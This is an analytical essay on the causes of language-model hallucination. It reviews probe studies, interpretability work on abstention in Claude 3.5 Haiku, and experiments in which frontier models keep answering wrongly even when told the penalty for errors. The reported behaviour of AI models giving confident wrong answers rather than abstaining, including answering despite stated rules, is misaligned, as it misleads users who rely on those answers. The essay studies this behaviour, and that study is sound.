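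The figures are rough. Each comes from a single run, and the number of questions varies widely between conditions. The ordinary retrieval condition is listed with more questions than the whole set contains. The paper also reports the Oracle's 89.1% inconsistently, giving 16,626 questions in one place and 1,997 river questions in another.

### What the perfect score measures

Ackermann and Emanuilov count an abstention as appropriate if the graph does not support the claim. The Oracle abstains when a claim is missing from the graph, which is almost the same rule, so the definitions nearly guarantee an abstention precision of 100%. *Incentives or Ontology?* later says the figure means that every answer the Oracle permitted was correct, but the original paper treats that as a separate measure.

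The score also depends on treating the graph as the truth. If a model gives a true answer that the graph lacks, the Oracle blocks it and the metric counts the abstention as appropriate. Ackermann and Emanuilov acknowledge such false abstentions as a drawback of the filter. The Oracle can also approve false answers, because a language model filled in about 15% of the graph's attributes. If it made up the length of a creek, the Oracle would approve an answer that repeated the invented figure. Ackermann and Emanuilov point out this circularity and recommend that future tests use only human-checked sources.

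The rules are a weaker safeguard than the headline result suggests. The system rejected only half of the claims that broke them, although the published algorithm should reject every one. A rule can also block a true claim. The paper's example of a check on philosophical influence is that the two philosophers' lifespans must overlap. Applied literally, this rule would reject the claim that Aristotle influenced Aquinas.

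### Why the experiment cannot separate the two explanations

*Incentives or Ontology?* treats the Oracle's success as decisive evidence against the incentive explanation. It argues that hallucination must come from the architecture rather than the reward, because hallucination disappeared when an outside system imposed the truth.

Suppose two models each give 40 false answers to 100 questions. One has a usable internal signal of what it knows, but training rewarded it for guessing anyway. The other has no such signal. A filter that holds the correct answers will stop all 40 false answers from both models, so its success doesn't favor either explanation of the errors.

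Kalai and colleagues would also have predicted the outcome. They describe a database that returns "I don't know" for any question it doesn't cover, which is much the same principle as the Licensing Oracle.

None of these conditions changed the reward while leaving out the filter, which would have allowed a comparison of the explanations. *Incentives or Ontology?* nevertheless reports that hallucination persists "even when incentives encourage abstention". The closest test used a version of Gemma, a small open model from Google, that Ackermann and Emanuilov fine-tuned to abstain. They replaced wrong answers in the training data with "I don't know" and trained the model to reproduce the edited answers, which is imitation rather than reinforcement learning.

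Two features of the experiment make it unsafe to conclude from Gemma's 56.7% that the model lacks a usable signal of what it knows. A supporter of the objection could fairly argue that the training method shouldn't matter much, because examples of good abstention ought to teach a model to use such a signal if it has one, and that Gemma's score looks like a failure to learn.

The fine-tuning seems to have gone wrong. The version of Gemma trained only on facts, with no abstentions, got 8.5% right, when picking one of five options at random would give 20%. Ackermann and Emanuilov say they trained it on the entire dataset, so it apparently did worse than chance on questions whose answers it had just been trained on. They suggest that new training overwrote old knowledge, but that would not explain a score below chance on the new material. A fault in the training or the marking seems more likely,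 and it could have affected the abstaining version as well.

The other difficulty is that the metric counts an abstention as a mistake if the graph contains the answer, even when Gemma knows nothing about the creek in question and is right to abstain. The score therefore measures agreement with a database that unaided Gemma couldn't consult, not Gemma's awareness of its own limits. The paper also assumes that chance is 50%, but a model that abstained at random would score whatever share of the questions counted as appropriate to skip. The paper doesn't report that share, and a score of 56.7% would be far better than chance if it was 30% but worse than chance if it was 70%.

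Other researchers have retrained models with rewards that penalise wrong answers, and their results are better evidence on this point than the Oracle's.

### "I don't know" is also a continuation

The structural argument could still be sound even if the experiments don't support it. A transformer does always produce a next word, but it can abstain by giving a high probability to the words "I don't know". The Oracle's own abstentions consist of those three words, and GPT-5-mini often abstained on SimpleQA without any such filter. *Incentives or Ontology?* itself describes abstention as "just another token sequence". Having to continue the text therefore doesn't prevent a model from abstaining. The argument depends instead on whether training can make abstention more probable on the questions that a model would get wrong than on those it would get right.

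Some architectures do make such a distinction impossible, and the preprint contains a proof for one of them. A trigram model, a type common in the 1980s and 1990s, predicts each word from only the two words before it. Kalai and colleagues ask it to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence beginning with "He". The right endings are "her mind" and "his mind". Both prompts end in "out of", so the model receives the same input and must respond the same way. It will be wrong at least half the time on average, whatever the reward.

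A proof that transformers can't register ignorance would have to show that questions a model can answer and questions it can't put the network in states that it could not be trained to distinguish. Ackermann and Emanuilov don't provide such a proof. A transformer can use the whole question, including the name in it, so a question about Einstein's birthday and one about a stranger's can produce different states. Researchers have to measure whether the differences between such states correspond to the difference between right and wrong answers.

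### Whether a weak signal predicts errors

*Incentives or Ontology?* itself gives a reason to expect some correspondence, since it says that a model has only "a weak continuation signal" on a thinly covered subject. Ackermann and Emanuilov stress that this is a fact about text and not an awareness of ignorance, but the threshold rule doesn't require awareness. A smoke alarm has no concept of fire, yet it is useful because smoke and fire usually occur together. Similarly, a measure of how well the training text covered a subject would be useful if models made most of their errors on poorly covered subjects, which both sides expect.

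Suppose that 50 of 100 questions concern well-covered subjects, where a model is right 90% of the time, and 50 concern obscure ones, where it is right 10% of the time. Each right answer earns a point and each wrong answer loses one. If the model answers everything, it gets 50 right and 50 wrong and scores 0. If it answers only the questions on well-covered subjects, it gets 45 right and 5 wrong and scores 40. Whether a subject is well covered is a crude signal that doesn't assess the truth of any particular answer, but it has an AUROC of 0.90 for predicting which answers are right.

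The numbers are invented, and the real relationship could be much weaker. A popular misconception has plenty of support in text but is still false. A model may also have memorised a fact that appeared only once, in which case a coverage signal would make it withhold a correct answer. These cases are the strongest part of the objection because they show that textual support doesn't always match truth. How much they matter depends on how common they are among the questions people ask.

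*How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* observes that a model may answer a question correctly once and hallucinate the next time, and denies that this reflects uncertainty about stored facts. Even if that is right, answers that change between attempts could still be wrong more often than answers that stay the same.

Some evidence suggests that probabilities over text can track correctness. Kalai and colleagues reproduce a chart from OpenAI's GPT-4 report that compares the model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions with how often it was right. The pretrained model was well calibrated, but its calibration worsened after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning changes a network's weights but not its architecture, so the architecture alone can't determine how well the probabilities track correctness. However, choosing among four listed options is a much easier setting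 than answering open-ended questions, where a model could invent any name or date.

The remaining premise is therefore the empirical claim that nothing in a model's output probabilities or hidden states predicts its errors well enough to guide abstention. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier work that found predictive signals in models' internal activations. If those signals work only on subjects similar to the ones researchers used to find them, Ackermann and Emanuilov's practical conclusion could still be largely right, because a model would learn to abstain on familiar kinds of question and keep inventing answers to the rest.

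## What hidden states reveal about a model's knowledge of its own limits

Researchers have measured whether a model's hidden states predict its errors. They found a fairly strong signal for errors about subjects that the training text barely covered, and a much weaker one for errors about subjects that it covered well.

### Probes, repeated samples and stated confidence

A model's hidden state at each word is a list of numbers, often several thousand. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict something from those numbers. To build one for hallucination, they collect a set of answers, mark each as right or wrong, and record the hidden state that accompanied it. A linear probe learns a weight for each number and combines the weighted numbers into a single score. The researchers train the probe without changing the language model, then test the probe on answers that were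 not in the training set.

Unlike a probe, sampling doesn't need access to the model's internals. Researchers only have to ask the same question several times, at a temperature above zero, and measure how far the answers agree. But this method detects inconsistency rather than error. Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026) point out in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* that a model that gives the same wrong answer every time will pass.

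Researchers can also ask the model how confident it is. They can request a percentage, or they can show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and measure the probability the model assigns to the word "True".

Each method gives every answer a score, from which researchers can calculate an AUROC. This measures discrimination, or how often a right answer scores higher than a wrong one. If three right answers score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two wrong ones score 0.6 and 0.2, there are six pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer scores higher in every pair except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. AUROC doesn't measure calibration, so halving all the scores would leave it unchanged, even though they would then greatly understate how often the model is right.

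### Models trained to predict their own accuracy

In an early Anthropic study, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues tried both asking models and training them. To test asking, they had models answer questions and then judge whether their answers were true. Answers that a model rated more likely true than false were right substantially more often than its answers overall, and this gap grew with model size. Without worked examples in the prompt, the models' ratings stayed close to 50%. Showing a model several of its own sampled answers before it judged one of them improved the ratings, especially on questions with short answers.

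They also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. For each question in TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, they sampled 30 answers and used the share of correct ones as the target. Unlike a probe, which leaves the model's weights unchanged, this method fine-tuned the whole model along with an extra output for the prediction. On held-out trivia questions, the largest model (52 billion parameters) reached an AUROC of 0.86.

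Such a model might have learned only which questions are hard for everyone. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of equal size, trained on different text, on questions that only one of them answered correctly. Model A predicted a 46% chance of being correct on the questions that only it got right and 41% on those that only model B got right. Model B predicted 48% on its own questions and 41% on model A's. The predictions therefore depend partly on the particular model, but differences of five to seven points are small, and the predictions probably reflect mostly general difficulty.

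That is less damaging than it sounds, because models tend to get hard questions wrong. The prediction also changed with the information available. When the model was asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, its predicted chance of answering correctly was 18%. The figure rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame was placed before the question, although the model had not been trained on questions with articles attached.

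### The "can't answer" pathway in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Training a model to make a prediction does not show that it would otherwise use such information. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for the mechanism behind abstention in Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's small production model. They built an approximate copy of the network out of "features", components that each tend to respond to a recognisable concept, and traced which features influenced which. They then checked the results by strengthening or suppressing those features in the original model.

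Haiku completed the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball" when run as a base model, without the chat format. When a user asked the same question in a chat, it replied that it was sorry but could find no record of him. Lindsey and colleagues traced the abstention to a group of "can't answer" features that appear to be active by default when a user asks a question. If the question is about Michael Jordan, features that represent known entities and known answers suppress this group, and Haiku answers "Basketball".

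Strengthening the "known answer" features made Haiku assign Batkin a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Suppressing the same features in the question about Jordan sometimes caused it to reply with a word such as "Underspecified".

The pathway can also fail. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named a famous image-recognition paper that he did not write. Several of the "known entity" and "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and suppressing them strongly enough made Haiku abstain. When asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who worked on the study, Haiku abstained without any intervention. The features seem to respond to whether a name is familiar. Familiarity is a useful guide to whether a model has stored a particular fact about someone, but a name can be familiar even when the model hasn't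 stored that fact.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found something similar with sparse autoencoders, a tool that breaks hidden states down into simpler components. Some of these components indicate whether a model recognises an athlete or a film. They found the components in a base model, yet altering them in the chat version changed whether it abstained. This suggests that pretraining had already produced the signal and that post-training connected it to the words "I don't know". The result is also direct evidence against the view that fine-tuning can teach a model only how to word an abstention, not when to abstain.

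Neither result shows how reliable the mechanism is. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the handful of case studies they published are the successes. Some interventions failed, such as strengthening the "unknown name" features to make Haiku abstain about Jordan, and those that worked had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. The circuit they describe is therefore only part of what decides whether Haiku answers.

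### What a probe finds that output probabilities miss

A developer without access to hidden states has to rely on output probabilities, which can make a signal look weaker than it is. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) compared hidden states with output probabilities in three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They sampled 1,000 answers from each model to each of about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and added the correct answer if it was missing. Another language model graded the answers.

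The researchers then scored every answer with a linear probe and with three measures based on output probabilities, including the probability the model gave to "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. They trained the probe mostly on questions the model could already answer, pairing its correct answer with a wrong one sampled at a higher temperature. They judged each measure by how often it scored the right answer higher in right–wrong pairs for the same question.

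The probe beat every measure based on output probabilities in all twelve combinations of model and question type. Its relative advantage over the best of them averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama 3 8B to 57% for Gemma 2 9B.

In one example, Gemma was asked which company makes the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76%, and when asked whether that answer was correct, it gave "True" a probability of 94%. The probe gave "BMW" only 2% and ranked "Volvo Buses" first among the six candidates. A system that relied on Gemma's output probabilities would have answered "BMW" with confidence, even though the probe's result was a good reason to withhold that answer.

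The example also shows why this is not yet a method for abstaining. The probe's score for "Volvo Buses" was 0.465, so a cut-off of 0.5 would have blocked the correct answer too. Gekhman and colleagues measured how well the probe ranks answers to a single question, but a model that has to decide which questions to skip needs scores it can compare across questions. A probe could put the right answer first every time and still score a wrong answer to an easy question above a right answer to a hard one. Their results therefore establish that hidden states contain information about correctness that the output doesn't express, but not how many errors a model could avoid by abstaining. (The probe sometimes ranked first a correct answer that the model had never produced in 1,000 attempts, which is a failure of recall.)

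### Errors that look like recall

The best evidence for the objection comes from *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025), which argues that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is drawing on stored associations, whether or not the result is true. The paper gives the example of Barack Obama, whose name often appears near "Chicago" in training text. That association could help a model complete a sentence about where he studied, but it could also lead the model to say he was born there. Both answers would draw on the same strong association, so the model's hidden states may look much the same.

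To test this, they gave two open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, 12,293 sentences to complete about people's parents, spouses and birth dates. To measure how much each wrong answer depended on the person's name, they prevented the later words from drawing on the name and recorded how far the model's output probabilities shifted. If the shift was larger than the average for correct answers, they classed the error as associated, meaning that a learned link to the person drove it. They classed the rest as unassociated, as when a model completes a sentence about an unfamiliar person with a plausible name.

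For Llama, this gave 3,506 correct answers, 7,381 unassociated errors and 1,406 associated ones. The table shows how well different signals separated each kind of error from correct answers.

| Signal in Llama 3 8B | AUROC, unassociated errors | AUROC, associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last word's hidden state | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
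| Popularity of the person on Wikipedia | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Every signal worked well on unassociated errors, but on associated errors the probability of the answer was no better than chance, and even the probe was weak. Mistral showed the same pattern, with the probe scoring 0.92 on unassociated errors and 0.63 on associated ones.

Retraining gave a similar result. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama to abstain on 1,000 questions where it had made unassociated errors and to keep its answers to 1,000 questions it had got right. It then abstained on 82% of new questions where it had previously made unassociated errors, 28% of those where it had made associated errors and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly. The training therefore didn't help it distinguish associated errors from correct answers. When they trained it on associated errors instead, it abstained on only 33% of new ones.

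This helps the objection only to the extent that such errors are common. In these data, about 16% of Llama's errors were associated, but the share was higher for famous people. In the most popular group, 14% of all answers were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors, so associated errors made up nearly 30% of the mistakes. In the least popular group, they made up about 1%. People presumably ask more often about well-known subjects, so the 16% figure may understate the share of associated errors in everyday use.

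The sorting method sharpens the contrast somewhat. It selects errors that, like correct answers, depend on the name, and these errors are likely to be harder to tell apart from correct answers in other respects too. Cheang and colleagues accept that this explains some of the similarity they found in the flow of information from the name. They reply that disturbing other parts of the network also had similar effects on associated errors and correct answers.

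The claim that hidden states reflect recall "rather than truthfulness" also goes further than the results support. An AUROC of 0.69 is well above chance, so the hidden states carry some information about truth even for the hardest errors. The probe behind that result read the hidden state just before the model answered, whereas Gekhman and colleagues' probe read it after the model had processed the question and a candidate answer together. The second kind of probe gave a very low score to the "BMW" answer, which looks like an associated error. Hidden states may carry more information about whether an answer is true once the model has processed that answer, but a single example that researchers chose as an illustration can't establish this.

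### How well a signal transfers to new subjects

Both of these studies tested their probes on the same types of question the probes were trained on, so the results do not show whether a signal found on one subject works on another. This matters because users ask about many subjects.

Kadavath and colleagues tested this by training one version of the 52-billion-parameter model to predict its accuracy on trivia alone, and another to predict its accuracy on trivia, arithmetic, story completion and short Python programs. They then tested both versions on those four tasks and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that neither had trained on.

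| Test task | AUROC, trained on trivia only | AUROC, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Story completion | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Python programs | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| School mathematics | 0.62 | 0.75 |

The version trained only on trivia did very well on arithmetic, perhaps because a sum's difficulty is easy to see. On the other three unfamiliar tasks, its AUROC was only 0.61 to 0.69. Broader training helped even on school mathematics, raising the AUROC from 0.62 to 0.75 without any examples of that task. Transfer also improved with model size. These models are old and newer ones may do better, but the results suggest that a developer who wants a model to abstain well on many subjects should train it on many subjects.

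Calibration transferred less well than discrimination. The trivia version was mostly underconfident on other tasks, and on story completion almost all its scores were low. If a developer chose a cut-off on trivia and applied it to story completion, the model would withhold most of its correct answers. The developer could choose a better cut-off with some marked examples from the new task, but would have no such examples for a subject that nobody anticipated.

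### How good a signal has to be

AUROC alone does not show whether abstaining is worthwhile, because that also depends on the penalty for a wrong answer and on how often the model is right. A model that answers 100 questions without abstaining and gets 40 right scores 40 − 60 = −20 at a penalty of 1 and 40 − 180 = −140 at a penalty of 3.

If a signal flags 80% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones, and the model abstains whenever an answer is flagged, it withholds 48 of its 60 wrong answers and 8 of its 40 right ones. That leaves 32 right and 12 wrong. With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, the score rises from −20 to 20. With a penalty of 3, it rises from −140 to −4, which is still below the 0 points the model would get by always abstaining.

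The general condition is simple. Answering the unflagged questions beats abstaining on everything if

right answers kept ÷ wrong answers kept > L

Here the ratio of right to wrong answers is 32/12, or about 2.7, so the signal is good enough for a penalty of 1 or 2 but not 3. About 73% of the remaining answers are right, which is below the 75% confidence threshold for a penalty of 3.

A signal that flags half of the 40 right answers and half of the 60 wrong ones leaves 20 right and 30 wrong. The model is still right 40% of the time, so the signal has only reduced the number of answers. Answering raises the expected score only if the penalty for a wrong answer is below 40/60, or about 0.67. The model should therefore answer everything if the penalty is below that point and nothing if it is above, as in the case the objection describes.

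Cheang and colleagues' results show where real signals fall between these cases. At a cut-off of 0.5, their probe flagged 87% of unassociated errors and 7.5% of correct answers. For associated errors, the figures were 60% and 32%. The table applies these rates to the same 100 answers, first as if all 60 errors were unassociated and then as if all were associated.

| Policy | Right | Wrong | Score at L = 1 | Score at L = 3 |
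|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 40 | 60 | −20 | −140 |
| Signal flags half of each | 20 | 30 | −10 | −70 |
| Signal flags 80% of wrong, 20% of right | 32 | 12 | +20 | −4 |
| Probe, if all errors are unassociated | 37 | 8 | +29 | +13 |
| Probe, if all errors are associated | 27 | 24 | +3 | −45 |
| Abstain on everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Using the probe to answer selectively is worthwhile even at a penalty of 3 when errors are unassociated, but barely breaks even at a penalty of 1 when they are associated.

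If a model's signal is a graded score, the cut-off can be made stricter. Suppose a stricter cut-off flagged 95% of the wrong answers and half of the right ones. That would leave 20 right and 3 wrong, for a score of 11 at a penalty of 3, compared with −4 at the original cut-off. The model would give fewer useful answers, but it would score better than blanket abstention. For associated errors, stricter cut-offs don't help much. At the best one that Cheang and colleagues report, the model would keep only about 1.3 right answers for every wrong one, so any penalty above 1.3 would favour blanket abstention. For unassociated errors, the best ratio is about 5.5, which is still too low for a penalty of 9.

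All of these results assume a model that is right only 40% of the time. A more accurate model can benefit from a signal too weak to help that one. If 80 of the 100 answers were right, answering everything would score 20 at a penalty of 3. The probe's rates for associated errors would leave about 54 right and 8 wrong, for a score of about 30. The difference in accuracy matters because associated errors are most common on popular subjects, where models are also right more often.

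### Absent signals and unused ones

When a model tries a question it can't answer correctly, it may have no internal signal that its answer is likely to be wrong, or it may have a signal that doesn't affect what it does. A new reward can teach the model which questions to skip only if it already has that signal.

Llama's unassociated errors are a clear case of an unused signal. The model gave these answers even though a probe could identify most of them, and fine-tuning on 2,000 examples made it abstain on 82% of new ones. It also withheld nearly 30% of the answers it had previously got right, so the training used the signal less precisely than the probe did. The training used imitation rather than a reward, but it shows that fine-tuning can make use of the signal. For associated errors, the signal is closer to absent, since neither the probe nor the fine-tuning did well on them.

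Behavioural tests can't settle which case applies, but they show how much models differ. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) put 3,000 questions to 14 models in August 2026, with search and extended reasoning turned off. A quarter concerned invented people, places or works, and another quarter concerned events after the models' training data ended. The rest concerned very obscure facts or values blacked out of documents. GPT-4o mini abstained or hedged on 27.5% of the questions, the lowest share, and Claude 4.5 Haiku did so on 86.1%, the highest.

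These percentages are approximate. Two people checked a sample of 560 replies and found that the automatic marking had understated caution by about 14 percentage points on average, and by less for Claude models than for the others. The four Claude models still had the highest overall scores in the study with the human labels. A range this wide is hard to explain by a limit that all language models share, so something in how developers train the models must have a large effect on whether they abstain.

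However, a model that abstained on every question would have scored 100% on this measure, so frequent abstention doesn't show that a model abstains on the right questions. Only the blacked-out documents had matching answerable questions, in which Şenol and colleagues restored the missing value. In 95.8% of these pairs, the models abstained when the value was missing and gave it correctly when it was present. That is excellent discrimination, but it concerns what a document contains, which a model can check by reading, rather than what the model has stored.

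The study also asked for the models' confidence in a separate message after each answer. GPT-5.4-mini, a newer model, abstained or hedged on 28.0% of the questions, almost the same as GPT-4o mini. But its calibration score on the questions it answered was 0.63, against 0.30 for the older model, where 1 is perfect. The newer model may have had better information about its errors and not acted on it. It could also have become better calibrated simply by stating lower confidence in general, since most of these answers were wrong. Across all 14 models, Şenol and colleagues found no link between caution and calibration, though with so few models they could easily have missed a moderate one.

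The objection therefore fails as a general claim, because several kinds of evidence show signals that predict a model's errors, and altering those signals sometimes changes whether the model abstains. It does hold when even the best cut-off for abstaining leaves too many wrong answers, given the penalty for them. The main example is associated errors about well-known subjects, and unfamiliar kinds of task may be another. For associated errors, Cheang and colleagues recommend checking answers against an outside source. Ackermann and Emanuilov's Licensing Oracle does this, so it may suit these cases even though their general argument goes too far.

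## Four frontier models told the penalty for a wrong answer

A model can contain a signal that its answer is probably wrong and still give the answer. A simple way to try to change that is to tell the model the penalty for a wrong answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues did this in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the *Nature* article that followed their preprint. They tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, four leading models of the time.

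### The stated rule and the consistency check

In February 2026, each model received all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, such as in which years Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes the test's three grades, which are correct, incorrect and not attempted. Its ideal model answers as many questions as it can and skips those it is not confident about. But developers often quote only the share of correct answers.

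In some runs the prompt contained only the question, which Kalai and colleagues call a closed rubric. In others it also contained the scoring rule, which they call an open rubric. At a threshold of 0.75, the rule was to abstain if the chance of being correct was below 75%. A correct answer earned 1, an abstention 0.75 and a wrong answer 0. This is equivalent to an error penalty of 3, because subtracting 0.75 from each score and dividing by 0.25 gives 1, 0 and −3. The four thresholds in the experiment (0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9) correspond to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. At a threshold of 0, the rule was never to abstain.

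They also tried a simple way of reducing hallucination. The model answered each question twice, independently. The same model then received the question with both answers and judged whether they were consistent. The system returned the first answer if they were consistent and "I don't know" if they weren't. At a threshold of 0, abstaining is pointless, so the model picked the better of its two answers.

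The article describes the experiment as stylised and says it is not a controlled comparison between models, because it used default settings and did not equalise costs. *Reproducing the experiments*, the guide to the code, lists costs of about $950 for Grok and $154 for Opus. Differences between the models therefore mean little, but each model's results can be compared fairly with and without the rule, or with and without the check. The guide also lists GPT-5.2 where the article lists GPT-5. Both give the same total cost to the cent, so they appear to describe the same runs, with the model mislabelled in one of them.

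### What the consistency check removed

The published scores at penalties of 0 and 1 are enough to calculate how often each model answered correctly, answered incorrectly or did not answer when the prompt stated no scoring rule.

| Model, no rule stated | Right / wrong / abstained, single answer | Right / wrong / abstained, with check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% / 28% / 1% | 61% / 9% / 30% |
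| GPT-5 | 49% / 44% / 7% | 42% / 14% / 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% / 47% / 4% | 36% / 15% / 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% / 30% / 33% | 34% / 20% / 46% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers given by Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok. It also removed about a seventh of the right answers from Gemini and GPT-5, and a little over a quarter of Grok's. Opus already abstained on a third of the questions, and the check removed only a third of its wrong answers and a twelfth of its right ones. All four models lost a larger share of their wrong answers than of their right ones, whereas critics would expect equal shares if abstaining merely reduced the number of answers.

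The check lowered every model's accuracy, though, so a developer who selected by accuracy would discard it. When the same answers were scored with a penalty of 1 for each error, the check raised scores by 7 to 23 points per 100 questions. Kalai and colleagues use this contrast to argue for open rubrics, but the gain appears even when the model never sees the penalty, so penalising errors is enough to make the check worthwhile. Stating the penalty also lets the same model guess on a test that rewards guessing and abstain on one that does not.

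They illustrate this by rerunning GPT-5-mini and o4-mini on SimpleQA. With no rule stated, GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of the questions correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and abstained on the rest, while o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. When told never to abstain, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini, the more cautious model, was no longer less accurate.

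That result also suggests that GPT-5-mini was not skipping questions at random, which OpenAI's earlier totals could not rule out. It was right on about 43% of the questions it chose to answer, but on only about 9% of the ones it had skipped when it was made to answer those too. The gap was smaller for Opus. Its overall accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when it had to guess, which suggests that it was right on roughly a quarter of the questions it had skipped, compared with 55% of those it had answered. Both models therefore skipped mostly questions they would have got wrong, without a second sample or a stated rule.

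### Scores below zero at penalties of 3 and 9

The next table shows the effect of the stated rule on a single answer, without the consistency check. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, quotes the scores for stated penalties of 3 and 9 from the article's extended data. Scores marked ≈ are calculated from the percentages above, so rounding could shift these scores by two or three points at a penalty of 3 and by eight or nine at a penalty of 9.

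| Points per 100 questions | L = 1, unstated | L = 1, stated | L = 3, unstated | L = 3, stated | L = 9, unstated | L = 9, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43 | 46 | ≈−13 | −5 | ≈−181 | −150 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 18 | ≈−83 | −31 | ≈−347 | −134 |
| Grok 4 | 2 | 22 | ≈−92 | −17 | ≈−374 | −119 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 14 | ≈−53 | −20 | ≈−233 | −101 |
| Abstain on everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

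At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero even though they had been told the scoring rule. A program that answered "I don't know" to every question would have scored higher than any of them. Kalai and colleagues call this strong overconfidence.

Stating the rule raised every score in the table, and with one exception the models abstained more at each higher threshold. The scores also limit how many errors could have remained. Gemini's −150 at a penalty of 9 is its number of right answers minus nine times its number of wrong ones, per 100 questions. If it had no right answers, it had about 17 wrong ones. If it had 71 right, as many as when it had to guess, it had about 25 wrong. The same calculation gives 15 to 20 wrong answers for GPT-5, 13 to 19 for Grok and 11 to 16 for Opus. With no rule, Gemini had 28 wrong answers, GPT-5 had 44, Grok had 47 and Opus had 30. GPT-5 and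 Grok therefore made less than half as many errors when told to answer only if at least 90% sure.

This was still far more than the rule allowed, though the models had moved in the right direction. By the same arithmetic, at most about three-quarters of any model's answers at that threshold were right.

A negative score doesn't show why a model answered too often. Suppose a model ranks its answers perfectly from most to least likely to be right, but assigns 95% confidence to answers that are right only 70% of the time. At a threshold of 0.9, it will answer too often and score below zero. A stricter cut-off would fix this, but it wouldn't help a model that can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The questions that Opus and GPT-5-mini skipped were mostly ones they would have got wrong, which points to poor calibration more than to that inability.

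Gemini 4 Carbon's results on AA-Omniscience would earn a positive score even at a penalty of 9, so a score below zero isn't inevitable. But that benchmark used different questions and its prompt named no threshold, so a stated rule can't explain the improvement.

### Whether the check makes answering worthwhile

The consistency check compares two of a model's answers, because if they disagree, at least one is wrong. It catches scattered errors better than repeated ones. A model that spreads its guesses evenly over ten towns gives the same town twice only one time in ten, so the check catches most of these errors. A model that names the same wrong town 90% of the time will repeat it in at least 81% of pairs, and the check will usually miss the error. In Cheang and colleagues' tests, associated errors were also hard to catch by repeated sampling.

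The table gives the scores with the check. Most are for runs with no stated rule, because those can be rescored at any penalty using the percentages.

| Points per 100 questions, with check | L = 1, stated | L = 1, unstated | L = 3, unstated | L = 9, unstated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55 | 52 | ≈34 | ≈−20 |
| GPT-5 | 30 | 28 | ≈0 | ≈−84 |
| Grok 4 | 26 | 21 | ≈−9 | ≈−99 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 14 | ≈−26 | ≈−146 |

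With no stated rule and a penalty of 3, answering is clearly worthwhile only for Gemini, according to the check. GPT-5 breaks even, and the other two models would do better to abstain on every question. At a penalty of 9, all four would do better to abstain on every question.

Combining the check with the stated rule should do better. Kalai and colleagues report that the check raised all four scores at penalties of 3 and 9 as well, and that at a penalty of 1 the combination beat either measure alone. At a penalty of 3, Gemini needed five more points to reach zero and the others needed between 17 and 31. A check that removes many errors could close those gaps. Positive scores would be surprising at a penalty of 9. To bring any of the four models up to zero, the check would have to remove at least two-thirds of the errors that remained after the model had seen the rule, without losing any right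 answers. When no rule was stated, it removed that share for three of the models but always lost some right answers too. Errors a model makes despite a strict instruction are also likely to be more consistent than those the instruction prevents.

The models' samples therefore contained usable information about errors, enough to justify answering at a penalty of 1 and in some cases 3. The check takes two answers and a third call to judge them. Judging gives the model another chance to think about the question, and some of the gain may come from that extra work, so it would be wrong to say that the models had this information and ignored it.

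The scores for single answers are better evidence that some information went unused. At a penalty of 1, Grok scored 22 when the prompt stated the rule and 21 with the consistency check but no stated rule. Opus scored 14 either way. One sentence in the prompt helped these two models as much as a second sample and a judge, so they must have had information in a single pass that didn't affect their answers until the prompt stated the rule.

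### Missing information or a rule not applied

A model could also have a usable estimate of its chance of being right but fail to compare it with the threshold. Moon tested this on open models, whose output probabilities researchers can read. The main set was 12 versions of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, taken from different stages of post-training.

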